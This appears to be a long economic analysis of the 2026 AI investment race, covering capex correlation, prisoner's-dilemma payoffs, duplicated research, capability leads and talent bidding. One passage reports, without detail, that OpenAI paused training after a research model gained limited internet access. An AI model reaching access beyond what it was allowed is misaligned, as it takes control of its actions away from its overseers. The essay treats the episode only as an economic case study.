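Pichai's later behaviour is stronger evidence. *Investment Ahead of Revenue* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the investment surge had "elements of irrationality". Three months later, Alphabet planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as it had in 2025. Fear of falling behind would explain why he doubled the budget despite his doubts, although he may have thought that other companies were the irrational ones.

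The most extreme statement, attributed to Google's co-founder Larry Page, is also the most poorly sourced. In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, Baker, a technology investor, says Page "apparently said internally" that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Baker gives no date or occasion and doesn't claim to have heard it himself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Page had become more involved in the company, which makes the remark more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

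Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Warnings about competition are usually weak evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that most companies preparing to sell shares include them, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out. Anthropic's warning is more specific than most because it ties the company's survival to research rather than to price or service.

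Executives may also want their rivals to hear them, because a competitor who believes that Google will spend whatever it takes has less reason to try to keep up. Politicians are another audience. Smith describes a White House dinner at which Zuckerberg promised at least $600bn of US investment through 2028 and was then caught on a live microphone telling President Trump that he hadn't been sure what number Trump wanted.

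Together, the remarks are decent evidence that executives fear being late, but weaker evidence that they fear particular rivals. None of them shows how much less a firm would spend if its rivals cut back.

### Why budgets rise together

*The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) reports the companies' February guidance for 2026 capex: $200bn at Amazon, $175–185bn at Alphabet and $115–135bn at Meta. By October, Amazon had raised its figure by 10 per cent, and the midpoints for Alphabet and Meta had risen by 11 and 12 per cent. Goswami cites Goldman Sachs's finding that analysts expected the hyperscalers' capex to grow by about 20 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but that it grew by more than 50 per cent each year. The analysts missed something that affected several firms at once.

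The order in which firms announce spending increases is little evidence of whether they are responding to each other. Large technology companies report quarterly results within a few weeks of each other, and they plan data centres long before that. A firm that raises its spending guidance a day after a competitor's announcement is probably not reacting to it.

Every firm also had good reasons in 2026 to raise its budget regardless of what its rivals spent. Demand was strong. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82 per cent in a year. Costs rose too. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Pichai discussed shortages of memory and power, which push up every firm's capex at once. A better model from any lab has a similar effect, since all the firms learn from it what the technology can do.

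A small calculation shows why the correlation cannot settle the matter. Take two firms, and let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts by which their spending departs from its usual trend. Suppose first that the firms ignore each other. Each one's spending responds to shared news d and to its own private news, e₁ or e₂:

s₁ = d + e₁ and s₂ = d + e₂.

The correlation between them is Var(d)/(Var(d) + Var(e)), where Var is the variance, d is the shared news and e is the private news. If the shared news has four times the variance of the private news, the correlation is 0.8.

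Now suppose that there is no shared news, but each firm matches a fraction b of the other's extra spending:

s₁ = b·s₂ + e₁ and s₂ = b·s₁ + e₂.

The correlation is then 2b/(1 + b²). If each firm spends an extra 50 cents for every extra dollar its rival spends, the correlation is again 0.8. A researcher with data only on the two firms' spending couldn't tell the two cases apart, however many years the data covered.

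Adjusting for demand is of limited help because firms build for the demand they expect in two or three years, which outsiders can't observe. If firms share an expectation that the researcher hasn't measured, their spending will move together and look like rivalry. A low correlation between firms' spending wouldn't rule out a race either, because a racing firm may cut its spending when its rivals raise theirs.

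### What would identify a response

A convincing test needs an event that changes one firm's spending for reasons unrelated to the demand for AI. Suppose a blocked grid connection forces one firm to cut $10bn from its planned spending. If a rival then cuts $4bn, it was probably matching about 40 cents of each dollar the first firm planned to spend. If the rival instead adds $3bn, it may be trying to exploit the delay.

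The second result would be harder to interpret. The competitor may get the first company's chips and the customers that company can no longer serve, and it would then spend more even if it had no interest in racing. Research spending would be a better measure than total capex because it depends less on which firm has room for customers in a given year.

Microsoft's $5bn cut in October 2026 is a small example of such an event, because late suppliers caused it rather than weak demand. In the fixed-prize example, each competitor would respond by adding about $1.7bn. That increase would be too small to detect in Alphabet's or Meta's guidance, since each gives a range $10bn wide. The same shortages may also have delayed the competitors.

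A larger financing shock may be under way. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 19 November that Wall Street had pledged to mobilise $500bn for Nvidia but had not yet provided any of it. This should hurt labs and neoclouds that depend on outside money more than Amazon or Alphabet. If Amazon then slowed its building while its own orders kept growing, that would be fairly good evidence that it had been spending because its rivals were. But lenders may be holding back because they doubt the demand for AI, and Amazon might slow down for the same reason.

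The clearest reaction to a rival so far involved staff rather than capex. Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race* relays press accounts of an internal memo from December 2025. OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping agents and health tools so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that OpenAI responds to Google, but the company moved effort between projects, and the accounts don't mention a larger budget.

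Baker sees the same kind of reaction among chip suppliers. Google, which makes its own AI chips, can offer a lab like Anthropic both chips and help raising money, and he thinks this makes it very hard for Nvidia not to respond with investments of its own. He attributes circular financing mainly to competition between Google and Nvidia, and only secondarily to the labs' need for money.

### An earlier test on drug companies

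The closest thing to a proper test comes from pharmaceuticals, which textbooks often use to illustrate patent races. For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten large drug companies covering more than 17 years. The records showed spending on individual research programmes, so the economists could compare firms working on the same medical problem. Five of the firms were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical R&D, according to Cockburn's later account in *Risk and Return* (1999), published by Britain's Office of Health Economics.

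Cockburn and Henderson first tested whether a firm spent more on a programme when its competitors did. They had to separate this from the effect of scientific news that would attract every firm at once, such as the discovery of a new enzyme pathway. One of their methods was to track the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treat each as a possible trigger for spending across firms.

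They found that a firm's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before. Its sales of that class of drug had a small effect. The correlation with competitors' spending was very weak, and it disappeared once they included measures of scientific opportunity. Year-to-year changes in spending weren't correlated across firms either.

The second test was whether one firm's success left less for the others to find. Cockburn and Henderson measured success by important patents per research dollar, counting a patent as important if the firm had filed it in at least two of the US, Europe and Japan. A firm whose competitors were 10 per cent more productive than average was itself about 2 per cent more productive. Rivals' discoveries seem to have helped, which is the opposite of what we would expect in a winner-takes-all race.

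These results are stronger evidence against simple tit-for-tat spending than against racing. As Cockburn points out, a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast opponent may sensibly give up, and a race in which the laggards give up would also produce a weak correlation. The study covered drug discovery but not the later clinical trials, where competition may work differently. Four pharmaceutical companies helped pay for the study. Cockburn and Henderson said that, without a measure of the social return, they could not judge whether the industry did too much research.

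The result can't safely be applied to AI. Drug companies kept their programme budgets fairly steady for three to five years at a time, whereas the five hyperscalers raised their capex by 69 per cent in 2025. Cockburn also thought drug research offered many prizes, while the hyperscalers appear to expect only a few winners in AI.

The method is also hard to apply to AI. Different drug programmes received different scientific news, which made it possible to separate the effects of news and rivalry. The hyperscalers all receive much the same news, and their annual capex from 2022 to 2025 gives only 20 data points. A comparable test would need the labs' budgets by project, which no lab publishes. Those budgets could show, for example, whether one lab spends more on coding models after another does.

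### The prisoner's dilemma and its payoffs

Many commentators nevertheless describe AI capex as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by spending heavily whatever the others do, yet all of them would do better if everybody held back. Buntz's two-by-two table shows that a firm that paces itself while its rivals invest will "fall behind", and that if everybody invests the result is "costly parity". Goswami argues that investing heavily is the dominant choice because falling behind threatens a firm's existence and overinvesting only costs it money, but neither writer measures the payoffs.

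The claim is that a firm loses by holding back when its rivals spend heavily, and gains by spending heavily when they hold back. If only the first part is true, a firm confident of its rivals' restraint would hold back too, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Reliable information about rivals' plans might then be enough to slow everyone down. If both parts are true, someone would have to enforce the restraint.

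The earlier example of four firms competing for a $400bn prize satisfies both conditions. The table shows one firm's expected profit when each firm spends either $75bn or half that.

| | Rivals spend $37.5bn each | Rivals spend $75bn each |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends $37.5bn | $62.5bn | $19.6bn |
| Firm spends $75bn | $85.0bn | $25.0bn |

When its rivals spend heavily, a firm that holds back saves $37.5bn but wins less often, so its expected profit falls by only $5.4bn. When its rivals hold back, a firm that spends heavily raises its expected profit by $22.5bn. In this example, the gain from getting ahead is about four times the loss from falling behind, although executives talk mainly about falling behind.

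Falling behind could be much worse than this, because the largest spender might win nearly everything or a firm might lose a business it already has, as Google could lose search. Those claims are about particular markets and need their own evidence.

Labs' public support for a joint slowdown doesn't show which game they are in, because firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race in both games. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone while its competitors continued. According to Scientific American, Anthropic wants the labs to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether firms would stick to joint restraint when they could gain by cheating.

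The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes a more careful argument about speed in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. It says that an AI company with no rivals would take its time building, see what its customers paid for and adjust its designs.

A hypothetical data centre shows how rivals can change that. It costs $10bn and is equally likely to be worth $16bn or $6bn, so building now brings an expected profit of $1bn. If the firm waits a year, it learns which value is right and can avoid building in the bad case. Waiting loses it $1bn of income, so its profit in the good case is $5bn and its expected profit is $2.5bn. A lone firm would therefore wait. But if a rival would take the site and the customers in the meantime, waiting is worth nothing, so the firm builds now, and half the time society ends up with a data centre worth less than it cost.

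This is probably the best argument that the spending is a race, because it holds even if AI turns out to be very valuable. But it requires real doubt about demand. A firm without rivals would have much less reason to wait if it had a queue of paying customers, as the cloud firms did by 2026.

Buntz also suggests that executives may overspend to protect themselves from blame, whatever the payoff to the company. An executive who overspends along with everyone else can say he followed the industry consensus, an excuse he wouldn't have if he waited and turned out to be wrong. Firms would then spend together even if restraint did them no harm. Shareholders could fix that by judging executives differently, without any agreement between rivals.

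### Firms that held back

Apple is the clearest example of a large technology company that doesn't have to spend as heavily as its rivals. Its capex was about $13bn in its 2025 financial year, roughly a seventh of Alphabet's. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple can spend less because it sells devices and can buy its AI from a company that did invest heavily. Apple's case is weak evidence about cloud firms, whose customers buy the computing itself. If AI assistants eventually make people care less about which phone they own, Apple may still be worse off for having spent less.

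Microsoft's case is a closer test. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped plans for several data centres and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Microsoft later hurried to catch up by signing many more leases, but it was still short of capacity in October 2026.

Microsoft probably lost some sales because of the slowdown, but a firm with too little capacity loses sales whether or not it has rivals. The loss due to the race itself would be customers who left for a rival and never came back, and a capacity shortage is not evidence that this happened. The slowdown was also mild, since Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment still grew by about 45 per cent in the financial year that ended in June 2025.

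Anthropic held back in a different way, by buying less computing than it might have. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February 2026 that if he bought enough computing for $1tn of revenue and earned only $800bn, nothing could save him from bankruptcy. Dubach says some competitors were spending three times as much. Buying less does not seem to have hurt Anthropic at first. By May, its revenue was running at $47bn a year, and Fortune (2026) judged that it had gained an edge over OpenAI.

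Anthropic then bought a great deal of computing very quickly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, as well as the rental of SpaceX's data centres. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800bn by October. The largest orders came after the revenue, as one would expect if demand drives spending. Because it bought late, Anthropic ended up renting from a competitor in a year when rental prices were rising. Its earlier caution was partly forced on it, because a young company can't borrow as Alphabet can.

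OpenAI's pause in 2026 is the most direct case of a lab stopping work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This shows that a leading lab can stop briefly while competing with its rivals. OpenAI would still have owed its cloud suppliers for the machines, so the pause did not cut its spending. If half of its planned $50bn of compute for 2026 was for R&D, eleven days of that was worth about $750m. The pause probably cost less, because it did not cover all of OpenAI's research.

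Such a short pause can't show whether a lab that holds back loses sales. Customers could keep using the existing models, and the effect of an eleven-day delay is hard to detect in later sales. But the cause of the pause had nothing to do with demand, which a good test requires. To use it, a researcher would have to know when the other labs heard about the pause, how long they expected it to last, and how much computing they put into training that month. Even then, a rival that slowed down might have been checking its own models for the same problem.

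## Measuring repeated research and how long a lead lasts

A lab can waste money on research even if it ignores its rivals' budgets, because it may pay to discover something that another lab already knows. In AI, a discovery is often a recipe, such as a better mix of training text or a cheaper way to test a design. Once the recipe exists, any number of labs could use it at little extra cost. If three labs each spend $100m to find the same recipe, society has spent $300m on something it could have had for $100m. A second data centre, by contrast, can serve customers the first had no room for.

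Labs keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't count how often they repeat each other's research. Outsiders can only estimate the limits of how much that research could overlap and look at how quickly rivals catch up.

### What labs spend on models they never release

Counting similar chatbots would reveal duplication only in final training runs, and labs spend most of their R&D compute on other things. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

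| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that the companies never released.

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final training runs from the number of arithmetic operations each model took to train. They divided that number by the operations a chip performs in an hour, assuming it runs at 15 to 35 per cent of its peak speed during the main phase of training, and multiplied the result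 by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because companies pay for research some months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with the models released one quarter later.

The results are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5m to $51m to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 24 per cent. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out research on its own hardware, so its true share is probably lower than the table shows. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs would make up a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, the estimates would have to be several times too low for final runs to make up most of the spending.

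Anthropic has since released evidence that supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, 10²⁶ operations cost about $250m, with a range of $120m to $560m. Anthropic spent $8.945bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third quarter brought the total to nearly $19bn. If half of that went to R&D, it would have paid for almost 40 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at $250m each.

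Some runs will have cost more. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks for a score, uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it could cost two or three times as much. "Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

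Kaplan was arguing about regulation, since some US laws apply only to models above that threshold. But the disclosure doesn't look self-serving. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic wants a threshold ten times lower, which it expects would cover more of its own models than of most rivals'.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing) had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to test their ideas. If he is right, much of the labs' spending on R&D compute buys better methods, which are what society gains least from paying for twice.

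### How much research could be repeated

Both earlier estimates of the five frontier labs' R&D compute in 2026 can serve as a base. The estimate from the labs' own bills is about $85bn, and the estimate from capex, before subtracting supplier profit, is $196bn.

Suppose that a fraction s of the labs' research overlaps, and that k labs each pay the same amount for every overlapping discovery. One of the k payments was necessary and the rest are repeats, so the repeated share of all research is

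s · (k − 1)/k.

| Case | Research that overlaps | Labs paying for each overlapping discovery | Repeated share | Out of $85bn | Out of $196bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 2 | 10% | $9bn | $20bn |
| Middle | 40% | 3 | 27% | $23bn | $52bn |
| High | 70% | 5 | 56% | $48bn | $110bn |

An upper limit on repeated research comes from assuming that OpenAI had the largest programme and made every discovery the other four labs made. All the research except OpenAI's would then be repetition. OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the five labs' computing at the end of 2025, so repeats would come to 72 per cent of the total, or $61bn on the first base and about $140bn on the second.

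The overlap figures are assumptions. The low case would require the labs to be researching mostly different things, which is hard to believe given how similar their products are. The high case would require them to learn very little from each other's releases and publications, or from the researchers who move between them. Something near the middle case seems most likely, though the evidence is thin.

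Counting only released models would have missed nearly all of this repetition. If final runs take 10 per cent of R&D compute, they cost the five labs about $8.5bn, of which at most $6bn could be repetition. Duplicated experiments could be a serious waste within AI research and still explain little of the data-centre boom. The middle estimate of $23bn is about 3 per cent of the $730bn that four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, and $52bn is about 7 per cent. Treating 30 per cent of the price as supplier profit would lower the $23bn to $16bn.

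In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how it allocates its compute. That would improve the estimate of total R&D, but it wouldn't show whether two labs ran the same experiment. Someone would have to read both labs' records to find that out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. The evaluators' job is to check safety, but with both companies' permission they could also compare a sample of experiments and count the matches.

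### When a second attempt is worth paying for

Some repetition is useful because research often fails. Suppose a new training method would be worth $10bn to society, an attempt costs $500m, and each lab has an independent 30 per cent chance of making it work. The first attempt adds $3bn of expected benefit. A second attempt helps only if the first fails, so it adds $2.1bn. The fifth still adds about $720m, more than it costs.

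If each lab had an 80 per cent chance instead, the second attempt would add $1.6bn and the third only $320m, so two labs would be enough. Repetition is therefore most wasteful when labs already know that something works. After a rival has released a model with a new ability, the other labs know it can be done, and there is much less reason for another expensive exploration.

The labs' chances of success also have to be independent. If the method fails because it stops working in large models, it fails at every lab, and the four extra attempts add very little.

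A cheaper way to insure against failure is to make one attempt at a time and stop at the first success. In the 30 per cent example, this would take 2.8 attempts on average instead of five and save about $1.1bn. But if each attempt takes three months, a successful method would arrive about four months later. Allowing for the chance that all five fail, running them at the same time is better only if getting the method four months sooner is worth more than about $1.3bn. Competing labs can't weigh this trade-off sensibly because they don't tell each other about failures, so a lab may start an experiment that a competitor abandoned the month before.

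Labs that take different routes to the same goal are not really duplicating each other, and it can be hard to know in advance which route will work. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But 机器之心 reports that o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 only 137. A company that judged progress by pretraining loss alone would have preferred the weaker model. This is good evidence for trying several approaches but weaker evidence for having several labs, since OpenAI tried both approaches itself.

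Competition can also lower prices. Existing customers' savings are a transfer from sellers, but society gains from the extra tasks people buy because prices are lower. In 2026 a shortage of computing capacity limited this benefit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Emberson and Sevilla that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing three- to fourfold. Repeated research made the shortage worse by using machines that could have served customers.

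Imitators also benefit from the leaders' research. They can read the leaders' publications, study how their models behave, or train on their models' answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $357m on R&D compute over year-long periods, around 7 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. A follower that can skip exploratory work should use a larger share of its R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

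When followers can imitate a leader cheaply, there is reason to value the leader's research more highly, because the leader earns little or nothing from what they learn. But followers could learn much the same from one leader as from five, so cheap imitation doesn't justify having five. The better argument for parallel research is that early experiments often fail, and this argument is strongest for ideas that nobody has yet shown to work.

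### How far ahead the leader is

The lead in frontier AI has so far changed hands too often for a winner-takes-all race, in which the first lab to reach some point keeps the prize. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's o3 was more than eight points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from February 2025. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score as 154, with an interval of roughly 152 to 158. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4.

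Anthropic's released models improved from 169.9 in June 2026 to 177.4 in September, or 2.5 points a month, so a three-point gap is small, equal to about five weeks of progress. This may overstate the gap, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's only in public ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The average gap was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025. In cyber security tests the lag was longer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises an October finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on those tests, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

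The commercial gap is much larger than the technical one. According to the same Epoch AI page, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Being a few months behind can't be the only reason, because the Chinese companies also charge less, have fewer advanced chips and sell mainly in a different market, and several of them publish open-weight models. But the figures are consistent with customers paying far more for a model at or near the frontier. A more direct test would be to measure how fast a model loses revenue after a better one appears.

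A race for a single prize is therefore a poor description of the top of this market. A lab five weeks behind the leader can still sell its model, while one that falls many months behind may have to compete with models that anyone can download. So each lab has a strong reason to spend enough to stay in the leading group, but a weaker reason to spend whatever it takes to lead it. Spending could still be excessive, because when all the labs speed up together, the leading group may stay the same.

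Scores for released models also leave out the labs' unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 that scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, or nearly three months of progress at the pace of June to September. An internal model from September scored 181.8, also above Fable 5.2. OpenAI has an unreleased model from November too, but Anthropic has no comparable score for it. The gap between the two labs' best models could therefore be much larger or smaller than three points, and either lab could be ahead.

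### Whether leads will start to grow

Leads have been short in the past, but they may last longer if AI now does much of the research, because the lab with the best model could then improve it fastest. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

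The public evidence for METR's estimate is Anthropic's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

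Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that reading out.

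Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they are also relevant to how much research labs duplicate, because Anthropic evidently believes it knows useful things its rivals don't. If so, labs' knowledge does not fully overlap at any given moment, although the rivals may now be spending money to discover the same things.

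Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to increase for the pace of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report. She reckons that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, because the rest of progress comes from training compute. She then assumes that finding new methods depends equally on labour L and experiment compute C, so research output is proportional to √(LC). With C fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Since new ideas also become harder to find, she puts the boost to labour today at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

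Under the same formula, a lab might buy more compute even if it had no rivals, because when labour quadruples, each extra unit of experiment compute adds twice as much research as before. Some of the growth in labs' R&D spending may therefore be a sensible response to having better AI researchers.

For a lead to grow, though, the leader has to improve faster than its rivals, not just faster than it did before. Suppose a lab is three points ahead and gains 2.5 points a month, while its rival gains 2. The rival needs six weeks to reach the leader's current level. After a year the gap is nine points, which would take the rival four and a half months to cover. If the leader's pace rises as its models improve, the gap grows even faster. The reward for being ahead early would then be large, and competition in AI would look much more like the races in the patent literature.

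If both labs instead double their pace, the gap stays at three points, but the rival covers those three points in half the time.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI is speeding up too. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's capability scores have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

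A leader's products can also help its rivals. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, suggests that Anthropic's public models may have been more useful for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones, and that many people at Google DeepMind may have been using Anthropic's models. A lab can limit this help by keeping its best model for its own researchers, as Anthropic was doing in November. That delays revenue from the model, which is a serious drawback for a company with enormous computing bills.

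Anthropic does not seem to believe that every week of lead is decisive. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment in the meantime, according to 机器之心. Six weeks is slightly longer than the lead its released models had over OpenAI's. But Anthropic may be giving up less than this comparison suggests, because it can continue reinforcement learning and other research during the delay, and its internal models may be further ahead than its released ones.

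## Judging the bidding for researchers

A lab that wants a rival's methods can repeat the research or hire someone who worked on it. Labs have hired aggressively since 2023, and the pay they offer is probably the best-known sign of an AI race. But much of that pay is probably a transfer rather than a real cost.

### What Meta offered in 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that offers of that size went to a few people in senior roles and weren't simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month with two colleagues, wrote publicly that they had not received $100m for signing. Both companies had an interest in what people believed about the offers, because Altman wanted to keep his staff and Meta did not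 want to raise the price of its next hire.

The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked there for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023 and later co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The package could have reached $1.5bn with top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Journal had reported that the sum covered at least six years, and a Meta spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous".

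Tulloch refused the offer. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms and left in September 2026, after the company had launched its Muse models. Some later accounts confuse the refused offer with the terms on which he joined. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), for example, describes a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1bn. There is no public evidence that Tulloch accepted a package of that size.

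### Hiring the staff without buying the company

Large firms have also paid billions to hire a start-up's leaders without buying the whole company. Usually the firm pays to license the start-up's technology, and the start-up passes most of the money to its investors and founders. Meta bought a minority stake in Scale AI instead.

| Start-up | Hiring firm and date | Payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
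| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650m | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | about $2.7bn | Both founders and about 30 researchers |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3bn for 49 per cent | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and some colleagues |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | about $2.4bn | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff |

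These deals are quicker than a takeover and have usually attracted less attention from competition authorities, although the UK regulator reviewed and cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The four payments come to about $20bn, less than half of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that bought something other than labour, since Meta now owns nearly half of a working company.

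Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, and Google brought him back three years later through a licence deal. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), relaying Business Insider, says he made several hundred million dollars on his shares and left for OpenAI about 20 months after returning. That was expensive for Google, but the payment to Shazeer was a transfer, which is not in itself a loss to society.

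The harm from these deals is more likely to fall on the companies left behind. Google and OpenAI pulled back from using Scale AI as a supplier after Meta bought a stake in the company, and had to find data elsewhere. Windsurf fared better because the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company within days and kept the product going.

### Stock pay and the market in late 2026

Ordinary pay packages at the labs add up to more money than the famous offers. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5m across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That is about $6bn in total. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts OpenAI's stock pay at 46.2 per cent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies.

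Kabir reports that Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7bn in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 each per month. That is about $1.3m a year for each of about 5,300 people. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16,956m for the quarter, so pay took 10 per cent of revenue. The $1.7bn can't include a $2.0bn non-cash charge for the company's donation-matching programme. Adding it would raise the share to 22 per cent.

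The two labs therefore pay broadly similar amounts per head but very different shares of their revenue. OpenAI's 46 per cent mostly reflects how small its revenue still was relative to its valuation, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI overpaid its staff.

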